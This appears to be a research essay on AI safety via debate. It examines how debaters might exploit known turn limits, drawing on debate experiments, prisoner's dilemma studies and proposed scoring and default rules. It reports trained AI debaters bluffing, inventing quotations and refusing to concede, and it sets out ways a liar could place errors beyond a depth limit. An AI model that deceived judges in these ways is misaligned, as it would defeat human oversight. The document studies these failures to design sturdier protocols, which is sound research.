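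Judges sided with the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker was right and 59% of the time when that speaker was wrong. They seem to have favored whoever spoke first, with the truth making hardly any difference.

The stories themselves could also explain the result, since the first speaker's suspect may have looked guiltier in most of them. Every debate about a given story used the same order, with the true side speaking first in two stories and second in the other two. Even with a hundred readers per story, this design effectively compares two stories with two others, so it can't separate the effect of the order from that of the story. Running every story in both orders would separate them.

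Liu and colleagues also limited what the models could do in the final turn by telling them to stick to the facts of the story and not to bring new evidence into the rebuttals. A bold new claim in that turn would have broken both rules. Public debating contests often have a similar rule, and AI debate designers could adopt it, but someone would have to decide whether a closing claim is new.

Another part of the experiment is closer to an unanswerable turn. To test the effect of rhetoric, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttal to be longer, heavier in jargon, logically flawed in a persuasive way, or anchored on an early piece of information. They left the other side's text unchanged, so it still answered the original version. The rewriting moved judges towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). An opponent able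 to answer the new version might have reduced this shift, but the experiment doesn't show by how much. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI models, so the effect of typical rhetoric is probably smaller.

Judges who correctly noticed which side was using these techniques chose that side less often than other judges (48% against 63%), but only 30% noticed. Warning judges about late claims might help in the same way, though people who notice such things may be better judges to begin with.

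Other researchers try to remove the effect of order. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had both debaters write their arguments at the same time and then swapped the order in which the arguments appeared. Kenton and colleagues told the judge in their three-turn debates to ignore who spoke last. Swapping is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the judge following an instruction.

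### Debaters trained to win

The training experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closest to showing false claims in a final turn. In the two-turn version, a model playing Alice solves a problem, and the same model playing Bob criticises the solution in the final turn. With the weakened judge, Bob learned to bluff by inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the question, and the judge often believed him.

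Bob behaved in much the same way in the three-turn version, where Alice could answer. So although his bluffing looks like endgame exploitation, it seems to come from the judge's weakness and did not require the last word. When Alice had the last turn, she learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob, but the judge's decisions were still better than in the two-turn version. Kenton and colleagues took these descriptions from partly automated readings of the transcripts and did not report how many false claims each turn contained.

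The training method would directly reward a successful lie in the closing statement. For each problem, it picks one turn at random, generates several versions of that turn, and plays each version through to a verdict. If the chosen turn is the last one, differences in reward depend only on how each closing statement affects the judge. The rebuttal also has its own prompt, so the model can learn habits specific to that turn.

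Bob conceded less over training, as Demski had predicted. One version of Bob's prompt told him to confirm that a solution was correct if he found no serious flaw. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded anything, because conceding lost him votes.

In early trials without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for long text, and a limit of up to 150 words fixed it. But Bob also spoke last in the two-turn game. Researchers could separate the effect of length from the effect of speaking last by giving Alice a reply of the same length.

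In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play a recursive game with a maximum depth. The game is based on prover-estimator debate, in which the estimator assigns probabilities to the prover's subclaims. When the debate reaches the depth limit or a simple enough claim, a stronger AI model checks the remaining claim. In principle, a prover could learn to place its errors deeper than the debate can go.

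The provers learned almost nothing. They behaved much like the original model, their average reward was around zero or below, and the estimators were right only about 60% of the time. In one transcript, the claim at the bottom of the tree had no direct connection with the claim above it. Guan and Hou mostly used a one-billion-parameter model, and the three- and eight-billion-parameter versions did no better. They kept the trees shallow to save computation and didn't measure hidden flaws. A prover that can't yet break up a claim coherently can't exploit a depth limit, so this experiment is weak evidence either way about stronger models.

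### An experiment that would test for endgame exploitation

None of these experiments told debaters the limit in one condition and hid it in another, and none reports how many false claims appeared in each turn. They show that turn order can matter and that trained debaters will bluff, but neither result shows that debaters lie more because they know when the debate will end. A fairly simple experiment could test that:

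1. Choose questions with a known support depth. The decomposition trees that Li and colleagues use are normally generated as the debate proceeds, so here the experimenters would fix them in advance. Counting primes is convenient. With equal halves and a judge who can check only 16 numbers, a false count takes four rounds to expose for the numbers up to 256, six for those up to 1,024 and twelve for those up to 65,536.
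2. Give each debate a random limit between three and eight rounds. State the limit in the prompt for half the debates. For the other half, say only that the debate will end at some point.
3. Run every question with each debater speaking first, and again with both speaking at once.
4. Let the debaters choose their own answers in some debates, to see whether a short limit makes them more willing to open with a lie. Assign a false answer in others, to see where a committed liar puts the error.
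5. Use a program that knows the true counts to mark every statement as true or false. Record the round, the number of rounds left and the support depth of each false claim.
6. Measure the judge's accuracy as well, since extra false claims do no harm if the judge ignores them.

Debate lengths have to vary in both groups, because debaters could otherwise learn a fixed length through practice. With random lengths, the groups differ only in what the prompt tells them.

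The main comparison would be between round four of debates that end there and round four of debates that continue. Debaters who know the limit and exploit it should make more false claims in round four when it is the last round. Debaters who don't know the limit can't tell during round four whether it is the last, so they should make false claims at the same rate in both cases. If the rates differ, something is revealing the limit to them.

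Because the experimenters know the support depth of each claim, the first of the five premises behind endgame exploitation holds by design, and the results would help to separate the others:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Debaters who know the limit make more false claims in the last round only | They save simple lies for when nobody can reply |
| Debaters who know the limit make more false claims that need more rounds than are left, starting early in the debate | They plan around the limit |
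| Both groups make equally many false claims that are too deep to expose | They go as deep as possible whatever the limit, so hiding it doesn't help |
| False claims increase but the judge is no less accurate | The judge discounts claims that nobody had time to test |
| Neither group makes many false claims near the end | These debaters don't exploit the limit, or haven't learned to |

The prime-number questions, with the range split into equal halves, would show whether debaters lie when the limit is too short, but not whether they can steer towards deeper claims. A second set of debates could test that by letting them split the range wherever they like. Ordinary questions would be a more useful test but harder to run, because experts would need to write out the argument trees beforehand, and a debater might still find a route they hadn't thought of.

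The researchers should test the models before and after training them to win, because an untrained model may not react to the limit, while a trained one may have learned which lies succeed. Models that debate with a stated limit would need separate training from those that debate with a hidden one, since a model trained with a stated limit might carry its habits over to debates where the limit is hidden.

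Suppose that 10% of four-round debates contain a false claim in the last round when the limit is hidden, and that stating the limit raises this to 15%. Detecting the difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 700 debates in each group. Pairing debates on the same question could reduce the number. Running these debates would take little compute compared with training the debaters.

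Misstating the limit would be an even more direct test. The researchers could tell trained debaters that a debate will last four rounds and then run it for six. If a debater claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024 because four rounds are too few to expose the lie, the two extra rounds will expose it. The debater should open with that claim less often when told the limit is six, even if both debates last six rounds. Economists make a related comparison when they vary what people know about the length of a repeated game.

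## Ending the debate at random

Most of this research uses the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 65 points if both cooperate and 35 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the other gets 10. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so two people who play once should both defect, even though each would score higher if both cooperated.

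Repeating the game can lead players to cooperate, because a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. If both know which round is the last, neither has any later cooperation to lose in that round, so both should defect in it. By backward induction, they should then defect in every earlier round too, which economists call unravelling.

If the game instead continues after every round with the same probability δ, the players never know that a round is the last. Suppose each will cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for good. A player who keeps cooperating gets 65 points a round, while one who defects gets 100 once and 35 a round after that. Cooperating is at least as good if

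65/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 35δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least 35/65, or about 54%. Lasting cooperation is therefore possible with a three-quarters chance of another round, but not with an even chance.

### Experiments with people

The economist Pedro Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested this with 390 students. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on. In the other half, the students knew the number of rounds in advance, and Dal Bó matched it to the average length of the random games. No two students met in more than one game. Each student played up to ten games under each rule, and most of the analysis leaves out the first three, when students were still learning. They cooperated this often:

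| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known round | 10.3% | – | – | – |
| Two known rounds | 13.3% | 6.9% | – | – |
| Random, two rounds on average | 30.9% | 26.1% | 19.9% | 12.5% |
| Four known rounds | 34.6% | 21.6% | 19.0% | 10.6% |
| Random, four rounds on average | 46.2% | 40.8% | 38.8% | 34.6% |

When students knew the game would last four rounds, they cooperated in the last round about as rarely as in a single-round game. When the ending was random, students cooperated more than three times as often in round four. The difference was already there in round one, which suggests that students looked ahead to the ending.

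They also responded to the payoffs roughly as theory predicts. In a second version of the game, Dal Bó raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 75 and the payoff for mutual defection to 45, which lowers the chance of another round needed to sustain cooperation to about 45%. When that chance was 50%, both players cooperated in 18.8% of rounds, against 3.2% in the first version.

Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, found a much weaker effect. They divided 80 students into four groups of ten pairs. One group knew that the game would last 22 rounds. Another knew only that it would last at least 22. For the other two, the game continued after round 22 and each later round with a probability of 1/6 in one group and 5/6 in the other. Over the first 22 rounds, students cooperated 41.8% of the time when they knew the end, 51.1% when the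 end was unknown, and 60.0% and 61.3% in the two groups with a random end. With so few pairs, these differences were not statistically significant. But cooperation fell significantly in the last three rounds only in the group that knew the end.

The design may explain why the averages differed so little. All four groups knew they would play at least 22 rounds, so a student in round five had at least 17 more to play under any of the rules. Each pair also played the whole game only once. In *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma* (2011), a later version of the paper, Normann and Wallace suggest that people may need to repeat the whole game before they act on backward induction.

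Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) show in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* how slowly people learn to defect earlier when they know a game's length. They reanalysed data on 340 people from five earlier experiments and ran a new one in which each person played 20 or 30 games of four or eight known rounds. They did not test random endings. In eight-round games with payoffs that favoured cooperation, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90% with practice, while last-round cooperation fell and the decline gradually spread to earlier rounds. People learned to cooperate up to a certain round and then defect. The best reply to someone who will defect from round five is to defect from round four, so defection starts slightly earlier as people gain experience. It had not spread to the first round after 30 games, but AI debaters can play far more games in training.

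Embrey and colleagues also tested whether a longer game protects cooperation by making it harder to reason backwards. They set the payoffs so that cooperating was equally risky in one eight-round game and one four-round game. First-round cooperation mostly stayed between 40% and 60% in both, so the extra steps of reasoning seem to have made little difference. A debate designer probably shouldn't expect raising a known depth limit to confuse debaters about the endgame.

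### Experiments with language models

Some language models cooperate much less when they know a round is the last. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play a set of games, most of them ten rounds long, and stated the number of rounds in the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round but did so only 57% of the time in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated.

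The newest models in the study played against fixed strategies, some of which defect, and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated with an opponent who had just defected. Its decline in cooperation may therefore have little to do with the approaching end of the game. Gemini's sudden drop to zero cooperation is harder to explain without the approaching end.

A model may also act a certain way in last rounds out of habit. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), groups of models had ten rounds to pay enough into a shared pool to reach a target. One model skipped the last payment in 93% of cases. It did so just as often when the group needed that payment as when the other players' fair shares would have been enough.

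Many models show no such effect. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models in a repeated dilemma, and only three cooperated less as the game went on, as people do. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model cooperated more when the prompt gave a chance of continuing than when it gave a fixed number of rounds, but it did not defect in the known last round. The ending had no effect on smaller models.

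The wording of the prompt can account for much of the difference between known and random endings. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated Dal Bó's comparison with six models. In games averaging four rounds, the models cooperated 37.8% of the time under a random ending and 24.0% under a known one. The gap was slightly larger, 33.3% against 16.2%, between two identical single-round games, one of which the prompt described as having a random ending with no chance of continuing. Two Claude models produced nearly all of the gap in the longer games, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated less under the random ending than under the known one.

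Models also differ in how they react to the chance of stopping. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), as this chance rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini became less forgiving and OpenAI's model became more forgiving. Gemini always defected at 75%. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier studies in which the chance of continuing made little difference to how often models cooperated.

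In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that were not told the length of a 15-round game kept cooperating about 90% of the time through the last round. The study did not test the same models with a stated length, so they might have cooperated as much if they had known it. None of these studies trained models to win the games they played, and a trained debater could learn to exploit an ending that an untrained model ignores.

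### What a random ending changes in a debate

In the prisoner's dilemma, a random ending sustains cooperation because each player can punish the other by ceasing to cooperate. Debate is zero-sum, so debaters have no cooperation to withdraw, and a random ending deters a liar only through the risk that another turn will expose the lie. The experiments show that some players behave differently when they know a round is the last, but because the deterrent in debate is different, they can't be used to estimate how much more honest debaters would be under a random ending.

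A random ending makes the final statement easier to judge. If a debater knows that nobody can reply, the judge has good reason to distrust what that debater says. If the chance of stopping is the same after every turn, the debater can't save a lie for the last turn, so the judge can treat the last statement much like the earlier ones. The debaters also share the advantage of having the last word nearly equally. With a 10% chance of stopping after each turn, the first speaker has the last word 53% of the time.

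Even when the debate ends at random, a losing debater still has a reason to lie instead of conceding, since the debate may stop before the opponent can answer.

### Demski's scoring rule

Demski proposed combining a random ending with a different way of scoring, so that such a debater would rather concede. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the game works like this:

1. One debater makes a proposal.
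2. The two take turns to reply. The debate stops with probability p after each turn, or when neither has anything more to say.
3. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement defeats the previous one, on the assumption that nobody will defeat the new one.
4. A convincing defeater earns 1 point and costs the other debater 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing earns 0. The points add up over the whole debate.

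In Demski's example, someone has found a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The first debater suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person might have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the second debater gets 1 point and the first loses 2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. This changes the judge's mind, so the first debater gets 1 point and the second loses 2. The second debater concedes, and both finish with −1.

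Now suppose a debater tells a lie that convinces the judge but that the opponent will refute if the debate continues. The liar earns 1 point immediately and loses 2 with probability 1 − p, so the lie is worth

1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average. This is negative whenever p is below one half. If being defeated cost only 1 point, the lie would be worth 1 − (1 − p) = p, which is always positive. At p = 0.1, the two values are −0.8 and +0.1. Conceding is worth 0, so the debater should concede if defeat costs 2 points and lie if it costs 1.

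The scoring rule works only if the ending is random. If the debater knows that a turn is the last, p is effectively 1 and a lie earns a full point whatever the penalty. The rule also assumes that one turn is enough to refute the lie. If refuting it takes k turns, and the liar loses 2 points only after the last of them, the lie's expected score is 1 − 2(1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.1, this is about −0.06 for six turns and +0.04 for seven, so a debater gains on average by telling a lie that takes seven or more turns to refute. A larger penalty would deter lies that take longer to refute.

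Another advantage of adding up points turn by turn is that a debater who has already lied has the same incentives on the next turn as one who hasn't. A single verdict at the end instead encourages a debater to keep defending a false answer. Demski also noted that training could score each statement using only the judge's reactions to it and to the reply. A debater trained this way would have less reason to plan many turns ahead, as endgame exploitation often requires.

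Shah objected that the first debater might open with a lie and the second might concede. Refuting the lie could earn the second debater a point, but if the first debater can then convince the judge with a dishonest reply, the refutation is also worth only 2p − 1, or −0.8 at p = 0.1. The penalty meant to deter liars would instead deter the honest debater, and the lie would stand. Shah thought this was worse than the zero-sum game, where a debater who concedes loses anyway and may as well argue back.

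The outcome depends on r, the chance that the first debater finds a dishonest reply that convinces the judge. The honest refutation is worth 1 − 2(1 − p)r. At p = 0.1, this is positive only if r is below about 56%, and the threshold approaches 50% as p gets smaller. Demski agreed that r would have to be below about a half in every case, which is a demanding standard for a judge to meet.

Demski later concluded that the scoring rule would help only in unusual circumstances. Like any other rule that relies on the judge, it fails to single out honesty if a convincing lie is always available. If convincing lies are hard to find during training, a losing debater can't keep arguing forever under ordinary scoring either, so there is less need for the new rule.

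The proposal also gives debaters a reason to cooperate with each other. Demski pointed out that if convincing lies are always available, the game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Attacking earns a debater 1 point and takes 2 from the other, so both would do better by leaving each other's claims alone. A random ending could help them keep cooperating, as it did for Dal Bó's students. Someone supervising the debates might not notice, because honest debaters with nothing to object to would also concede quickly.

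### Fixed and random endings compared

Suppose a debate has an opening round followed by ten recursive rounds. It reaches every lie up to ten rounds deep and none beyond that. Now suppose the debate instead has a 10% chance of stopping after each round, including the opening one. It then lasts ten rounds on average, one fewer than the fixed debate. It reaches a lie d rounds deep with probability 0.9ᵈ, because it has to continue d times to get there.

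A designer could also combine a guaranteed number of rounds with random stopping. The last column of the table shows a debate with six guaranteed recursive rounds and then a 20% chance of stopping before each further one, for an average of ten in total.

| Depth of the lie | Fixed limit of 10 | 10% chance of stopping | Six rounds, then 20% chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 73% | 100% |
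| 6 | 100% | 53% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 35% | 41% |
| 11 | 0% | 31% | 33% |
| 20 | 0% | 12% | 4% |
| 63 | 0% | 0.1% | almost 0% |

Ending the debate at random gives some chance of catching deep lies, but shallow lies are no longer certain to be caught. If debaters told equally many lies at depths of three and twenty rounds, the fixed limit would catch 50% of them and the random ending 43%. But debaters who know the fixed limit have no reason to tell the shallow ones. If they told only lies twenty rounds deep, the fixed limit would catch none and the random ending 12%. A debater who can keep adding levels can escape both, since the random ending almost never reaches a lie 63 rounds deep.

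In the dispute over 173 primes, the liar wins half the time with a fixed limit of four and never with a limit of six. With the 10% chance of stopping, the liar wins about 23% of the time if the judge guesses whenever the debate stops too early. A fixed limit is therefore better when designers know how deep the disputes go and can run enough rounds. A random ending is more useful when they don't know the depth. It does worse on shallow lies, but guaranteeing some rounds first avoids most of that disadvantage.

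### Practical problems

A debate that ends at random has no maximum length. With a 10% chance of stopping each round, about one debate in 200 would run to at least 50 recursive rounds. Under OpenAI's 2019 character limits, that could mean more than 8,000 words for a judge who is supposed to decide within ten minutes. Designers therefore need a hard cap, which creates a known last round.

Economists have argued about the same problem. According to Normann and Wallace, Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich objected that subjects know an experiment can't go on forever, so backward induction still applies. Dal Bó agreed that subjects know this, but argued that they still expect more rounds when the chance of continuing is higher. With a three-quarters chance of continuing, students still cooperated 31% of the time in round twelve, so cooperation did not collapse when the end was distant and uncertain.

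In a debate with ordinary scoring, a distant cap does limited harm. If debates have a 10% chance of stopping at each round and a cap of 30 recursive rounds, only about 4% of them reach the cap, so debaters rarely get to use a lie they saved for the last round.

Under Demski's scoring, a cap on the number of turns can also affect earlier turns. Suppose every statement has a convincing reply and conceding ends the debate. The debater with the last possible turn will attack, because nobody can answer. The debater one turn earlier expects to lose 0.8 points by attacking, and so concedes instead. That makes it safe to attack on the turn before, and the pattern alternates back to the start. Whether the second debater challenges the opening proposal then depends on whether the cap is odd or even, not on whether the proposal is true.

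Telling the debaters different things about the cap might weaken this reasoning. In *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012), one player was told the true number of rounds and the other a number five lower, and neither knew whose number was true. In theory, the players could then cooperate until the second-last round, and many did cooperate. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, proves that cooperation can survive even when the players' private deadlines are very closely related. These results concern cooperation, so they matter more for Demski's scoring than for a zero-sum debate.

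Debaters can also learn in training when debates tend to end. Suppose a designer picks a length between three and eight rounds, each equally likely. A debater in round three has a one in six chance of being in the last round. The chance rises to one in three in round six, one in two in round seven, and certainty in round eight. A constant chance of stopping after each round avoids this pattern, because a debater in round eight is no more likely to be in the last round than a debater in round three.

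Random endings also make training noisier. One debate in ten would stop right after the opening round, and the same statement could win or lose depending on when the debate stopped. In the prime example, 23% of verdicts would favour the liar and so reward a false answer. Designers could reduce the noise by running debates to the cap, asking for a verdict after every round, and weighting each verdict by the chance that the debate would have stopped there, but this takes more of the judge's time. When training compares several versions of the same turn, as Kenton and colleagues did, designers could take less of the judge's time by giving every version the same stopping point, so that none wins merely because its debate ended at a better moment for it.

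Debaters must not be able to predict or influence the random draw. If a program picks the length at the start, debaters might learn it from the prompt, a log file or the amount of text they are allowed to write. Drawing after each turn, as Dal Bó's students did with their die, prevents such leaks because the length isn't set in advance. Letting the judge decide when to stop would be riskier, because a debater could learn which statements lead a judge to end the debate and save a lie for that moment.

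## Who should win when the depth limit is reached

A debate with a hard cap will sometimes end while the debaters still disagree about a claim that the judge can't check. The designer needs a default rule to say who wins in that case, and there are four main options:

- The claim stands, so the debater who defends it wins.
- The claim falls, so the objector wins.
- The judge decides on its face, going by how plausible the claim looks.
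- The question stays undecided, and neither debater wins.

Debaters will know this rule as well as the limit, and each option encourages a different kind of lie.

### One dispute under four rules

In the earlier example, Alice states the number of primes up to 1,024 and Bob disputes it. The debate is limited to four halvings, but the judge needs six. It ends with Alice and Bob disagreeing about how many primes there are from 961 to 1,024, a range of 64 numbers that contains 10 primes.

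If claims left unresolved at the depth limit stand, Alice wins with the true total of 172, but she also wins with 173, or with 180 if she spreads the extra primes over several blocks. She wins with any false count that Bob can't expose in four rounds, so claimants learn to hide false claims.

If unresolved claims are rejected, Bob can get the true total rejected by insisting on 171 until the rounds run out. Alice can foresee this, so she will look for a claim she can defend in time. She might say that there are no more than 512 primes. This is easy to prove because no even number above 2 is prime, but it is of little use to anyone who wants the count.

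A judge who decides by how plausible a claim looks has to rely on prior expectations, so this rule favours the falsehood that best fits them. A judge who knows that about one in seven numbers near 1,000 is prime will expect about nine primes in a block of 64. Nine then looks slightly more plausible than the true figure of ten, and a liar who says 171 beats an honest debater who says 172.

If a debate that reaches the depth limit has no winner, a debater who is about to lose has a reason to stall. Suppose the limit is six rounds, which is enough to expose 173 if Alice has to split the range into equal halves. If she can split off 16 numbers at a time instead, the rounds run out before 173 is exposed, and the debate ends without a result.

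Designers are choosing between accepting false answers and rejecting true ones. Suppose 100 debates reach the limit, and the disputed claim is true in 70 of them:

| Default rule | False claims accepted | True claims rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim stands | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| The claim falls | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| The judge decides, but can only guess | 15 | 35 | 0 |
| The question stays undecided | 0 | 0 | 100 |

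If accepting a false claim is c times as bad as rejecting a true one, letting claims stand does 30c units of harm and letting them fall does 70. Letting them fall is therefore better when c is above 7/3, or about 2.3. A judge who guesses always does an amount of harm halfway between the two.

This calculation treats the 70 true claims as fixed, but debaters will adapt to the rule. If claims stand at the limit, more of the claims that reach it will be false. If claims fall, objectors will prolong disputes over true claims that they would otherwise have conceded. Adaptation therefore adds to the errors each rule already causes, and a designer who picks a rule using data from untrained debaters will probably underestimate them.

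It also matters who can prolong a dispute. When the claimant writes the breakdown, there is a good case for rejecting unresolved claims. Alice would then lose if she split off 16 numbers at a time, so she would choose equal halves, and Bob couldn't prolong the dispute because he only picks which half to pursue. The sampling protocol of Li and colleagues has a similar rule, under which Alice loses if her argument is too sensitive to errors. Rollup dispute games instead accept unanswered claims, which is safe because they have enough levels to settle any dispute.

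### The default in OpenAI's 2019 rules

Under the 2019 rules, when the depth limit reaches zero, the judge decides the winner from the transcript. But the framework overall tended to let claims stand, because it treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. Barnes and colleagues found that this made the framework vulnerable to obfuscated arguments.

The problem came up in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes played both sides. She knew the water had to squirt equally far from both if there was no friction, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, which says pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. The pressure therefore seemed to be higher in one pipe, so its water should squirt further. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't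 find the mistake, so under the framework's assumption the argument would stand.

Barnes could have asked the judge to compare the two arguments as wholes, since the one about perpetual motion was simpler and more convincing. But the team wanted debate to depend on judges ruling on one very small claim instead, because they expected that to work better in fields the judge doesn't understand. The same reasoning counts against letting judges decide unresolved claims on their face, since the debate has failed to make those claims small.

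A false total can survive even if the debate reaches the bottom. Suppose both debaters know the exact count for a very large range but can only estimate the counts for most of its parts. The liar adds 1,000 to the total, estimates the count for each half, and adjusts the estimates to add up to the false total. The opponent can't tell which half is further from the truth, so picks one at random. Each choice roughly halves the expected error in the part still being debated. After 15 halvings, the expected error is about 0.03, so the judge will nearly always check a correct count. The false total then stands because the opponent has shown no flaw.

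Rejecting such arguments instead would also mean rejecting honest arguments that are too large to check, since the two can look much the same to a judge. Barnes and colleagues also worried about draws, and listed delay and confusion as ways for a dishonest debater to force one. A debater who would otherwise lose gains from any rule that leaves the question undecided.

The 2019 rules also make it hard to set a default that favors either the debater making a claim or the one objecting to it. Both debaters make arguments and objections in every round, and the dishonest one chooses which objection to pursue. If unresolved claims are accepted by default, that debater can choose an objection to its own claim, defend the claim in the last round and win when the debate stops. If they are rejected by default, it can instead choose one of its own objections to the honest argument. Tying the default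 to the answer that opened the debate would prevent this, because the burden of proof would stay with the same debater throughout.

### Pleading ignorance

In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested instead that a debater may claim the question can't be settled within the limit, but has to persuade the judge of this. In their holiday example, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob could answer by naming an advantage of Bali that the judge thinks no advantage of Alaska offsets.

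When the question is about a game, the debaters can test the claim by playing it, as in the earlier example where Alice had to avoid losing before the 100 moves ran out.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with two small game trees. One player, max, moves first and wants a high final value, while the other, min, wants a low one. The question is whether the value with best play is 4 or less. Some lines take three moves, but the debate allows only two.

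In one tree, min can reach an ending worth 4 or 2 on the second move, so the value is at most 4. The tree's three-move lines don't change this, so max can't win by claiming ignorance.

In the other tree, max moves to a position where min must choose between an ending worth 10 and a position where the game continues. Min avoids the 10, which uses up the debate's two moves. The value is 5, which nobody can show in two moves, but max has shown that the answer depends on what comes next. If the hidden position were worth 3 instead, the two moves would look the same. Accepting the claim "4 or less" would be wrong if the hidden value is 5, and rejecting it could be wrong if it is 3.

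A debater has to justify this result. If every unresolved question were simply left undecided, anyone could get the same result by using up the rounds. The difference is clearest when it is easy to work out how many rounds are needed. In the dispute over primes, simple arithmetic lets either debater prove that four equal halvings leave 64 numbers, four times as many as the judge can count. If the limit is six, the same arithmetic shows that the debate can reach a block of 16, which the judge can count. Alice's plea that the limit is too low then fails, because six rounds would be enough to expose her false count.

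Most questions have no such formula, and the judge can only see whether the debaters settled them in time. A debater who keeps raising objections may then appear to have proved that the question is too hard. The rules of a board game restrict how a losing player can delay, and a debate in ordinary language would need similar restrictions, such as requiring debaters to accept the consequences of their earlier statements.

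Irving and colleagues warned that debate is useless if pleading ignorance always wins. They thought designers could only partly detect this failure. Designers will notice if debaters plead ignorance on nearly every question, but they may not notice when a debater confidently answers a question that is out of reach and the opponent fails to convince the judge that it is. Testing debaters on questions with a known support depth would help with both problems. Pleas of ignorance should fail when the limit is deep enough and succeed when it isn't, and designers could count how often pleas wrongly succeed or fail.

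The same paper suggests that when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, debaters could state how confident they are in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. Debaters could also give an answer between a firm claim and a plea of ignorance. For example, they could say that the last block probably contains between 8 and 12 primes, which is true and more useful than no answer. Irving and colleagues expected people to find such arguments hard to judge and said the idea needed testing.

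### What theory says about choosing a rule

Economists have studied how a listener should decide when debaters have more to say than there is time to hear. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, imagine a decision that depends on five facts. Each fact favours one of two debaters, and the listener wants to choose whichever debater has at least three. Both debaters know all five facts and can't lie about them, but the listener has time for only two arguments. There are 32 possible combinations of facts, and the best rule for each format makes this many mistakes:

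| Format | Mistakes in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One debater makes both arguments | 4 |
| Each debater makes one argument at the same time | 5 on average |
| One debater makes an argument and the other replies | 3 |

The best rules treat some arguments differently from others, even though every fact carries the same weight. A listener who lets a single speaker win with any two favourable facts makes ten mistakes. The listener makes only four if the speaker must present either two of facts 1, 2 and 3 or both facts 4 and 5. A speaker with three favourable facts can always meet this condition, but many speakers with only two can't.

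When one debater replies to the other, the best rule specifies which replies count. If the opening speaker cites fact 1, for example, the other can win only by citing fact 2. A reply citing fact 4 is just as true, but the listener takes it as an admission that fact 2 favours the opening speaker. People seem to reason in a slightly similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to counter an argument about Tuesday's television programmes with equally good evidence about either Wednesday or Thursday, and about 69% chose Wednesday.

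A debate judge could similarly reject a claim at the depth limit if the debater who made it has dodged a direct question about it. This would be effective against a debater who could have answered if the claim were true. But it would also punish an honest debater who doesn't know the answer, as in the debate about the two pipes.

Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a rule that makes no mistakes. One debater claims that three facts are favourable, and wins unless the other shows that one of them isn't. This is a strong argument for letting unrefuted claims stand, but it depends on the opponent having time to refute a false claim and knowing which part is false.

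Without that guarantee, the rule can pick the wrong winner. In 16 of the 32 cases, the claimant has fewer than three favourable facts and should lose. If the debate ends before the opponent can reply, letting the claim stand gives the wrong result in all 16, and rejecting it gives the wrong result in the other 16. If the opponent has time to reply but misses one false claim in five, the rule makes 3.2 mistakes on average, slightly more than the best rule based on one argument and one reply.

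The right default therefore depends on what the debaters know. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) studies an arbitrator who sets compensation using evidence from a plaintiff and a defendant, without knowing how well informed either side is. Shin works out how the decision rule should change with the quality of their information. For debate, this suggests that an unrefuted claim should count for more in a field where the opponent usually finds errors. Designers could estimate how often opponents find errors by planting some in arguments.

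Heckett and Conitzer (2025) study the general problem in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*. Their judge announces in advance how likely each debater is to win for every pair of arguments the two might make. The judge can verify the arguments, and each debater can also say nothing, so the rule must also set the chances of winning when a debater is silent.

In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage rises have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Two economists each present four historical cases. One side has 32 cases to choose from and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know which. Both can find four, so producing them proves nothing. The politician can still learn something by saying in advance that cases from countries with seven-letter names will count for more. Name length is irrelevant to the economics, but the side with more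 cases is more likely to have some that qualify.

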